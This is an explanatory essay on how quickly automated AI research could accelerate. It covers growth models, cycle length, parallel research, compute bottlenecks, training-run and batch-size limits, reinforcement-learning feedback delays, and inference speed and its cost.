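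Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects growth to reach infinity, so it is more useful to ask how many cycles it takes to reach the limits of what better algorithms can do. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI can fully automate AI research. If each cycle tripled efficiency, a company would need 13 cycles to reach the low end and 34 to reach the high end.

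If cycles stay at six months, that would take between 6.5 and 17 years. If they shrink to a floor of one month, it would take between 30 and 51 months. The floor prevents growth from reaching infinity in both cases, but the second company still reaches the same point in about a quarter to a third of the time.

Ord treats AI development as one loop with a definite length, which is a large simplification. He says himself that the loops range from seconds for redesigning scaffolding, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a new way of printing chips. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. That seems likely, but the average cycle length depends heavily on how soon they do. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a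 model learns from feedback on its attempts.

### The time to retrain a model

When AI improves its own algorithms, the slow part of the cycle may be training each new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, adds this delay to a standard growth model. It concludes that if progress would accelerate without retraining, it would still accelerate with retraining, though somewhat more slowly.

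A training delay need not stop the acceleration, because the delay can shrink. When algorithms become more efficient, a company can use part of the gain to train faster instead of training a better model. If efficiency rises fourfold, for example, the next run could use twice the effective computing of the last one and still finish in half the time. The cycles then get shorter as progress continues, as in Ord's example.

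Forethought also simulated the process in a spreadsheet and found a larger slowdown.

| Length of the first training run | Effect of retraining on how long the explosion takes | Total length, except with very extreme parameter values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 3 times as long | More than 10 months |
| 30 days | About 2 times as long | More than 7 months |

The theory gives a smaller slowdown because it assumes that companies have been shortening their runs for some time, so the runs are already very short when the spreadsheet's version begins. Companies might not do this, because a company competing to release the best model has a reason to keep its runs long. It might shorten them only once the delay had become a serious problem, and in that case the spreadsheet gives the better estimate.

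Both versions depend on how short training runs can get. Ord expects the time to train a new generation to eventually reach a minimum, and a run also has to be long enough to produce a model worth using. Measurements of real training runs can provide more evidence about that minimum than a growth model can.

### A ceiling on how many researchers can help

A company can also try to get around slow steps by doing more of them at once. In the standard model this always helps to some degree, because a larger L always means faster progress. Trammell's robot factory was an example of a limit on how much research effort a field can use at any moment. To model that limit, he adds an input called parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps people or AIs divide up work, do it in parallel, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research is then the smaller of raw research effort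 and parallelization technology.

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers, the most its tools can coordinate, and this number suddenly rises to a million. In the standard model with λ at 0.5, progress becomes ten times faster, but in Trammell's model it gets no faster until the tools improve.

He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard result holds.
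- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion. Researchers have compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast research inputs grew, and inferred that the feedback would be strong enough to cause one. Trammell accepts that the comparison is informative, because if algorithms had improved more slowly than inputs grew, his model would not produce an explosion on fixed inputs either. But he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, in which case past growth would provide little evidence about a ceiling that research had rarely reached.

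Trammell has no estimate of how high the ceiling is or how fast it rises. He expects that replacing human researchers with AIs could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump, because AIs can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly. But copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, which could limit the gain. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

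Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT (a small open-source language model) train more efficiently, and would measure how far each group got in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could get before this happened. The fixed period matters because a problem gets harder as a group makes progress on it, and this could be mistaken for crowding. One weakness is that experiments on a small model are quick, so the results might show how well agents coordinate but reveal little about research in which each test takes weeks.

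### Starting the next experiment before the last one ends

Even a chain of dependent experiments allows some parallel work. Suppose that each experiment takes a week and has two possible outcomes, and that the outcome determines which experiment comes next. A team can start the first experiment together with both of the experiments that might follow it, and all four that might follow those. That makes

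1 + 2 + 4 = 7

experiments at once. At the end of the week the team looks up the result of the first, then the relevant one of the next two, then the relevant one of the last four. It has settled three dependent steps in one week. A chain of 20 steps then takes 7 weeks instead of 20. The team runs 45 experiments in total, and never uses the results of 25 of them.

Settling *d* steps at once takes 2^*d* − 1 experiments, so each additional step roughly doubles the number needed. A team that runs 15 experiments at a time finishes the 20-step chain in 5 weeks. Running 1,023 at a time shortens this to 2 weeks, and finishing in a single week would require more than a million.

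If the team can predict each outcome correctly 90% of the time, it can run only the experiments on the path it expects, using less than half as many chips as running both branches. Three experiments a week then settle an average of 2.71 steps (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), so the 20 steps take about eight weeks.

The method fails in several common situations. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes instead of two, settling three steps takes 111 experiments at once. The second experiment can't start early if it needs something the first one produces, such as a trained model or a line of altered cells, or if a surprising first result suggests an experiment nobody had thought of. And if the team has only enough chips for one experiment at a time, the delay comes from a lack of compute.

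The extreme version of the method would be to try everything at once, but Trammell calculates that this can't work for AI models. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Training avoids this search by making a long series of small adjustments, each depending on the last.

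### Whether insight has to be serial

The problem is harder when nobody can list the possible next steps in advance. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that this is normal at the frontier of research, where each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so more AI agents can't shorten the chain. Liang uses this to explain Amodei's estimate for biology. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is serial insight, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. But the 90–10 split is an assumption, and the match with Amodei's guess isn't evidence for that split.

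Liang's model describes a task as a number of decisions, E. For some fraction of them, the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also have to check the AI's output, correct its mistakes and divide up the work. Liang assumes that each of these four kinds of effort grows in proportion to E and concludes that the total does too, a step he calls "essentially bookkeeping". A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the effort. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't confirm the result independently.

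The result also concerns human effort rather than elapsed time. Liang assumes that the decisions are approximately independent, so several people can make them at the same time. The paper's model of teams works this way, and the time to finish a task in it grows only with the square root of the task's size. Liang's claim that insight is serial is therefore a separate view about how discovery works, not a result derived from the model.

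Coordination limits how much time AI saves in the team model. For a task of 5,000 decisions without AI, the best team has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With AI that cuts the work per decision to a tenth, the best team has about 18 people, but the time only falls to 55, mainly because Liang assumes that people have to combine everything the AIs produce and that combining takes longer the more the AIs produce. If AIs did the combining, the same formula would give a time of about 32.

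An argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Liang cites, gives some indirect support for serial insight. Patel argues that if adding researchers helped, laboratories would already have moved thousands of them onto their hardest problems. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about Intel and has the same weakness. Laboratories might hold back because good researchers are scarce or because large teams are hard to coordinate, and neither would make insight serial.

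Even if insight is serial, an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of it in a few days, as Liang accepts. Serial insight therefore limits the gains from adding researchers but not from speeding them up, unless each insight also requires a slow experiment. Liang's model leaves out physical waits.

Liang identifies AI that learns during a task as the development most likely to prove the framework wrong. If fewer decisions were new to the AI as the work went on, the effort people spend explaining what they want could grow with the logarithm of the task's size instead of in proportion to it. Researchers could test this by giving AI agents increasingly long tasks of the same kind and recording how much human attention each one takes.

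### When compute runs out first

Larger teams of AIs and speculative experiments both use chips, so a company may run short of compute before waiting time limits its progress. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, research needs the inputs in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

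The differences are very large. Suppose research labor and compute start out equally important, and labor then grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
| 1 | About 32 times |
| 2.58 | About 330 times |

(At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half work and half waiting, even though nothing in it refers to time.)

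Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed. One version of their model gave 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes, so automating research labor could lead to accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. The other version gave about zero, which makes them strong complements, so automation probably couldn't have that effect.

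The two versions disagree because they use different units for compute. The first counts raw computing, which has become much cheaper while wages have not fallen, and companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. When buyers shift their spending towards an input that has become cheaper, economists infer that it can replace the other input.

The second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. If computing costs a tenth as much but the largest model needs a thousand times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much. Companies that spend more on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it. The same spending would look like substitution if the price of an experiment had fallen.

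The data can't settle which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu say that their measures of research compute and wages are limited. They estimated research compute for all four companies from a single ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This affects the second version most, because applying one ratio to every year assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

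Even if the second version is right about the past, companies might behave differently after automation. If a company aimed for a fixed level of capability (a variant of Greenblatt's suggestion for AutomatedCorp), each gain in efficiency would let it run more experiments near the size of its target.

Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that supports the need for large experiments: better pretraining algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. If some improvements help mainly at large scale, researchers who run only small experiments will underrate or miss them. If large experiments also take longer, a company needs more time as well as more compute, because it can't simply replace them with quick ones. Whitfill and Wu's data contain no run lengths, so their estimates can't distinguish a shortage of chips from a long wait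 for results.

A better estimate would come from an experiment inside an AI company. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. If the teams also recorded how long their experiments took, the data could show how much of the limit comes from waiting. Replacing some of the human labor with AI labor could save money. It would cost even less to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

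### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues study a question that is easy to confuse with how fast AI research can go. They ask when progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. In the version of the model that they compare with data, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

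- how much algorithmic efficiency improves in the long run when research effort rises by 1%;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get more efficient.

They put the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points. To sustain the acceleration, those seven points would have to at least triple research effort, or about 15% per point.

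Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived has been about 9% per point, and that seven points would therefore not quite double research effort. The 9% estimate relies on a reported productivity gain that they consider very likely too high. But they also think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

This condition does not include cycle length, so a company with a six-month cycle and one with a one-month cycle could both meet it. Similarly, knowing that an epidemic's reproduction number is above 1 does not show how long each person takes to infect the next. Burtsev's R has a similar threshold, but he then adds a delay, which determines how quickly the growth appears. The length of the delay would therefore neither confirm nor refute the forecast of a self-sustaining acceleration.

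Waiting could still affect the threshold indirectly. If smarter AI produces better plans but those plans have to wait for experiments, research effort rises less per point and the second number falls. Cunningham and colleagues describe how bottlenecks like this could make an acceleration temporary. AI might greatly improve one process in training while another process that it can't improve comes to account for nearly all of the cost.

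Their calculation may also leave out a source of growth. In the Cunningham model, more capable AI helps only by getting more research work out of the compute that runs the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, adds that an AI with better judgment also gets more progress out of each unit of experiment compute. The paper estimates that this progress per unit recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the capabilities index, a rise of about 16% per point. The effect on research as a whole depends on the share of spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If that share were half, better judgment would add about 8% per point, roughly half of what the threshold requires.

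*TasteVal* puts its estimate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress after the full automation of coding. This raises the share of simulations in which better judgment alone keeps accelerating progress from 51% to 88%. The result assumes that the recent rate holds over the whole forecast, which a trend measured over a few generations of models only weakly supports. But unlike most inputs in these models, better judgment could reduce both limits at once. A company that chooses its experiments better needs less compute for the same progress, and it may also need fewer rounds of experiments. Extra chips can reduce the number of rounds only by running several branches at once.

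## Measurements of how short training runs and AI reasoning can get

The growth models need a minimum length for the development cycle, and training the next AI model may take up much of that cycle. The thought experiments assumed minds that think 30 or 50 times as fast as people. Engineers have measured parts of training and reasoning, so it is possible to estimate how far a company could shorten a training run and how fast a model can reason today.

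### Why training happens in steps

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each training step, the computer measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of examples (the loss), calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the loss (using the gradient), and makes those changes. This method is called gradient descent. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 has finished. The number of steps is the serial depth of the run.

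A company can split each batch across many chips and average their results. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so each step can go further and the run needs fewer steps. But once a batch is very large, its gradient is almost exact, so doubling the batch again doubles the computing per step and hardly improves the step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade with a formula:

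(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes. S_min is the fewest steps that can reach that level with batches of any size, and E_min is the fewest examples that can reach it with any number of steps. With enough chips, S determines the wall-clock time, while E determines the amount of computing.

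If a run takes twice the minimum number of steps, the first bracket equals 1, so the second must also equal 1 and the run needs twice the minimum number of examples. The batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size. If the run takes only 1.1 times the minimum steps, the first bracket is 0.1, so the second must be 10 and the run needs 11 times the minimum examples.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
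|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If each chip handles a fixed number of examples per step, going from the first row to the second takes ten times as many chips, makes the run 5.5 times as fast, and increases total computation by about 80%. Another tenfold increase in chips makes the run only 1.8 times as fast and multiplies computation by 5.5. As chips are added, the main limit on a run's speed therefore shifts gradually from compute to latency.

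McCandlish and his co-authors admit that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", but it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude on eight tasks. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for a standard image-recognition test to millions of time steps for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. They also found that larger batches become useful as training goes on, because a better model makes subtler errors, and working out how to correct them takes more examples. Developers already take advantage of this by increasing the batch size during training, as Meta did with its model Llama 3 405B (*Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models*, 2024).

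Newer work has measured how the critical batch size grows in language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that Zhang and colleagues had published the year before, in which the critical size depends mainly on how much text the model trains on:

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

D is the total number of tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. The critical batch size is about 0.4 million tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens, and about 4 million for a run on 152 billion. The number of steps is the total number of tokens divided by the batch size, so at the critical batch size it is proportional to D^0.53. Training on ten times as much text then requires about 3.4 times as many steps. Serial depth still grows with the scale of training, but much more slowly than the amount of computing.

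The limit may also be looser than this law implies. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best achievable loss varied by no more than 0.004, although the largest batch cut the run from about 40,000 steps to 5,000. The law would put the critical batch size for that run at 1.2 million tokens. A different training method may explain the discrepancy, but the result comes from one fairly small model. A company may also choose not to use the fastest workable batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model.

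### When communication delay sets the limit

Each step also takes time, because each of a model's layers needs the output of the one before, and chips that share the work have to exchange results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how much these delays matter.

They measured that an Nvidia A100 chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, however small the matrices are. Sending a message between chips takes about as long again, so they allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication. Their simplified model has 100 blocks of layers and needs at least four multiplications in a row for each block, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. One training step therefore takes at least

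400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

and extra chips can't shorten it. Today's runs are nowhere near this limit, because a single multiplication in them typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then asked how large a run could fit into three months. Above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data, so adding chips still makes the run faster, but less efficiently. Above about 10³¹ operations, the unavoidable delays alone would take longer than three months, and adding chips would not help. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and estimates that the computing used for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, runs would grow from Grok 4's size to 10²⁸ operations in about two years and to 10³¹ in about six.

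The same equations give the shortest possible time for a run of a given size. In the simplified version, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, so the shortest time grows with the square root of the run's size. A run the size of Grok 4 uses a twentieth as much computing as the 10²⁸ limit. It could therefore be shortened to about 20 days before its chips became much less efficient, using about 4.5 times as many chips as it would need over 90 days. With an enormous number of chips used very inefficiently, it could finish in about 15 hours.

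These times are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their limits could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, which would change the times by a factor of 3 to 10. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast the critical batch size grows with the computing used. They assume it grows with the sixth root, while other researchers reported something close to the cube root. Zhang's law gives a power of about 0.24, between the two, if developers increase the amount of text with the square root of computing. With the most optimistic assumptions, the upper limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ operations. A run that large would need more energy than the world uses in a year, so latency would never be what stops a company from training a larger model.

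Faster connections between chips would help less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could cut the delay by about tenfold at most, which would make the shortest training run ten times shorter. To shorten it further, developers would need larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers.

So if today's models took at least a month to train, that would be due more to a shortage of chips than to a physical limit. But the estimate covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, testing and repairs after failures take additional time.

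### Why companies train for months

Companies could train much faster by putting more chips on a smaller model, but they have been making their training runs longer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100 chips. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020.

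There are economic reasons to stop somewhere. A company that starts later has less time to train before its planned release, but it can use better chips and algorithms. If those improvements together multiply the value of a dollar of computing at a steady exponential rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing for the money, so

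*g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year

and the best length is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months, and expects actual runs to reach this length around 2027 if they keep growing. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had put the maximum at 14 to 15 months.

This maximum would shrink if AI sped up research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give a best length of about one month, because a company that trained for longer would finish with an outdated method. The formula doesn't account for whether companies have enough chips to shorten their runs.

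Developers don't seem to have followed the formula closely. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs and found that their chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which is odd if developers time their runs to get the best hardware. The longest run lasted six months. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

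Training runs usually last about 90 days because companies make a commercial choice about how good a model to release and when. That length is therefore poor evidence of how long a run would take if a company urgently needed the next model for its own research.

### Getting an answer without a full run

Most tests of an idea don't need a full training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that most research computing goes to experiments at various scales, to generating training data and to models that are never released. They used new evidence that emerged after the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market. The finding covers only how computing is divided, so it doesn't show how long researchers wait.

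How much time a small experiment saves depends on how many chips a company gives it. Suppose a training run the size of Grok 4's takes 90 days on a company's whole cluster, and a pilot needs a thousandth as much computing. The company could run a hundred pilots at once, each on 1% of the chips, and get all the results after nine days. It could also run them one at a time on the whole cluster. The first result would then arrive in about two hours, and each pilot could build on the last.

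In practice, a small run can't use so many chips efficiently, because both its model and its critical batch are smaller. By the square-root rule above, cutting the computing to a thousandth shortens the fastest efficient run by a factor of only 32, from 20 days to about 15 hours. The company would then run about seven pilots at a time. The hundred pilots would still take nine days in total, but the researchers could change their plans about fourteen times along the way.

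Researchers use scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as compute increases, to predict how a method will perform at full size. They train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it. For two hypothetical methods, the table shows the part of the loss that training can still remove.

| Computing, relative to the smallest run | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
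| 10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A laboratory would reject the better method if it tested only the smallest size, but by testing the first three sizes it could see the ranking change and predict the result at the fourth. It might need several runs at each size to be sure, because real differences between methods can be as small as the random variation between two runs of the same method.

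The best batch size for a small run can be wrong for a large one. By Zhang's law, a batch of 4 million tokens is far too large for a run on 1 billion tokens but about right for a run on 152 billion. A developer who copied the setting from the small run would make the full run take about ten times as many steps as necessary. The gap that Cunningham and colleagues reported between efficiency gains at small and at frontier scale is further evidence that results from small runs may not hold for large ones. Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible, can therefore produce good methods for that scale without showing which of them will work at a larger one.

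Another way to save time is to stop unpromising runs early. Fully training eight methods that each need eight days on the whole cluster would take 64 days. A laboratory could instead train each for one day and keep the best four, train those for a second day and keep the best two, train those for two more days, and let only the winner finish. That would take 20 days. However, this could eliminate the best method, because some methods learn slowly at first and overtake the others later. Developers also usually make the update steps smaller towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, so unfinished runs with different step-size schedules are hard to compare.

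Continued training starts from an existing model instead of an untrained one. If a laboratory wants to know whether new data improve a model's mathematics, it might add the data in the last tenth of a 90-day run and have its answer in nine days. Much reinforcement learning work can also start from a finished model. But continued training can't easily test changes to the number of layers or to anything else that shapes a model from its first step. To test those changes, a laboratory still needs to train a model of some size from scratch, and the retraining delay in the growth models applies in full only to changes of this kind.

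Together, these methods replace most long experiments with short ones, but progress still has to wait for a few large runs to confirm that the changes work at full size and in combination. If they don't, it may take another large run to find out why.

### When feedback arrives late

The main stage of training uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to finish an attempt, or episode, before it can learn from the result. Simulated episodes can be very short. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours of training.

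Suppose instead that a model is learning to run advertising campaigns, and that each campaign shows its result after 30 days. A company with 100,000 copies of the model can run 100,000 campaigns at once and use the results to improve the model, but finding out whether the improved model does better takes another 30 days. The company gets about twelve rounds a year whether it runs 100 copies or 100,000. Extra copies work like a larger batch. They make each update more accurate, but beyond some number they hardly reduce how many updates the model needs. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent learned from tens of thousands of games running in parallel, which made its batches larger but did not shorten any game.

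If a model needed 500 sequential updates (an invented number), and each update required completed episodes from the latest version of the model, the minimum training time would depend on episode length as follows.

| Length of one episode | Shortest time for 500 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 3 weeks |
| 1 day | 16 months |
| 30 days | 41 years |

Instead of training a model for 41 years, a company could start new campaigns every day. After the first month, results would arrive daily and the company could update the model each time. Each result would come from a month-old version of the model, which works if the model has changed little since then. The company could also reward early signs of success, such as first-day sales. This shortens the episode, but the model may learn to produce good first days followed by bad months. The company could also train on records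 of past campaigns, which are available immediately but only cover what people have already tried.

The most attractive solution is to avoid training on slow tasks. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the publication Transformer that an AI with an efficient enough learning algorithm could learn mostly in digital environments. If it quickly picked up law, video games and drug prediction, it would probably need only a small sample of real-world tasks to confirm that its abilities carried over. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, thinks much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that collecting enough data would take months and that the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to an intelligence explosion.

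The dispute is mainly about whether skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. Researchers could measure this by training a model only on tasks that finish within an hour and testing it at several stages on tasks that take a week or a month. If its results improved about as much on the long tasks as on the short ones, slow feedback would matter little. Each test would still take a month, but a company can run thousands of tests in parallel and needs far fewer than 500 in sequence.

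Part of the delay that Transformer describes comes from a shortage of skilled labor, not from episode length. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, says that there are too few experts to design the tasks. Twice as many experts would presumably produce more environments in the same time.

Other signals come only from deployment. A developer can't know whether customers will keep using a product for three months until three months after its release. With millions of users, it can measure first reactions within hours, but it still has to wait three months for the retention result. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The result can still guide a later model if that model has the same problems.

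### Clock speed and thinking speed

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a data center can produce millions of tokens per second for thousands of users while each user's answer still appears slowly. For research that can't be split into parallel parts, the speed of a single chain of reasoning matters most.

Yudkowsky's comparison of neurons with processors might suggest that machines will think millions of times faster than people. Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate of training limits, argues against this inference in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. One tick of a chip's clock does not complete any useful piece of thought. To use an A100 efficiently, a matrix multiplication has to take at least 100 microseconds, and a model with 100 layers needs about 200 of them in a row for each token:

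200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

That allows 50 tokens per second. Erdil concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people, though they were much better at parallel work. His calculation refutes the argument from clock speed, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. One estimate in the discussion below the post equates 50 tokens per second to about 20 words per second, compared with perhaps one word per second for a person typing quickly.

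Standard services still run at about the speed Erdil calculated, but the fastest ones are now much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as standard, which would put standard speed at about 54 tokens per second. The speed and the speedup are OpenAI's own maximum figures, and only selected customers have access to the service. It runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, so data travels shorter distances than it would between separate chips. Cerebras and the startup Gimlet Labs are aiming for 3,000 tokens per second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*.

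The essayist Gwern thinks much larger speedups are possible. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, he starts from a test in which a mid-sized model on Cerebras hardware wrote 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to go faster, including designing programming languages that need fewer tokens, training models to reason in fewer words, removing layers, running several short attempts in parallel and keeping the best, and building chips with one model's parameters wired in. He wouldn't be surprised if combining all ten cut the task to 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold improvement.

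That figure is a guess, and some of the ten methods overlap. For example, a model that already reasons in very few words gains less from a language that saves tokens. Several methods also take time to carry out. A company that wants a chip built for one model has to design and manufacture it while newer models keep appearing. Gwern's more general point, that no law of nature ties a human-level AI to human speed, is stronger. Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds is for one kind of chip used efficiently, and a company willing to waste hardware can get below it.

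### What speed costs

Faster AI output usually costs more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic charged six times the normal price per token for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. Running the fast version for an hour therefore cost as much as running 15 copies at normal speed for an hour, and the copies would together write six times as much. The copies are the better purchase for 15 independent tasks, but the fast version is better for one long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a fast mode at twice the standard price and half-price options for customers who can wait.

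Prices include profit and reflect demand, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-off between how fast each AI copy runs and how many copies can run at once. A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis measures this more directly by counting how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt while each agent gets answers at a set speed. Repeating the benchmark at several speeds would show how many copies a company gives up to make each one faster. Total capacity can grow without any single answer arriving sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for serving agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, but neither figure measures how fast one agent thinks.

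Faster models can also be less capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it is a smaller model, and the company says it performs worse than the full GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*. Extra speed can also be used to improve quality, because a model that writes 14 times as fast can produce 14 times as much reasoning in the same wall-clock time. Tokens per second are a poor measure of thinking speed because models can need different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. If one model needs 10,000 tokens and another needs 1,000, the first has to write ten times as fast to finish at the same time. A comparison with people would have to measure how long each takes to do the same task equally well.

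Faster reasoning shortens only the part of an experiment spent on reasoning. OpenAI says that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is turning this into several rounds within a working day, but it gives no times. For the 14-fold speed-up to cut a 12-hour overnight batch to three hours, writing tokens would have to take up about 81% of the original time. If it took up half, the batch would still take almost six and a half hours. For a batch that mainly trains new models, the faster service would save very little time.

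## Records of where time goes in engineering work

The hypothetical ten-day project included eight days of waiting, but that number was invented. Records of real engineering work can show whether it is realistic. The most useful records come from software development, where computers log almost every step and AI has already changed how fast people write code.

### How developers spend their days

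*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers about how they had spent their last five working days. The developers typically spent about 12% of their time on meetings and other communication, 11% on writing new code, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing code. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and they answered during a company-wide push on security that may have changed how they spent their time.

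The 11% is a share of a person's working hours, not of a project's wall-clock time, so it can't be put into Amdahl's formula to conclude that instant coding would speed up software projects by only 12%. AI can also help with debugging, design and testing.

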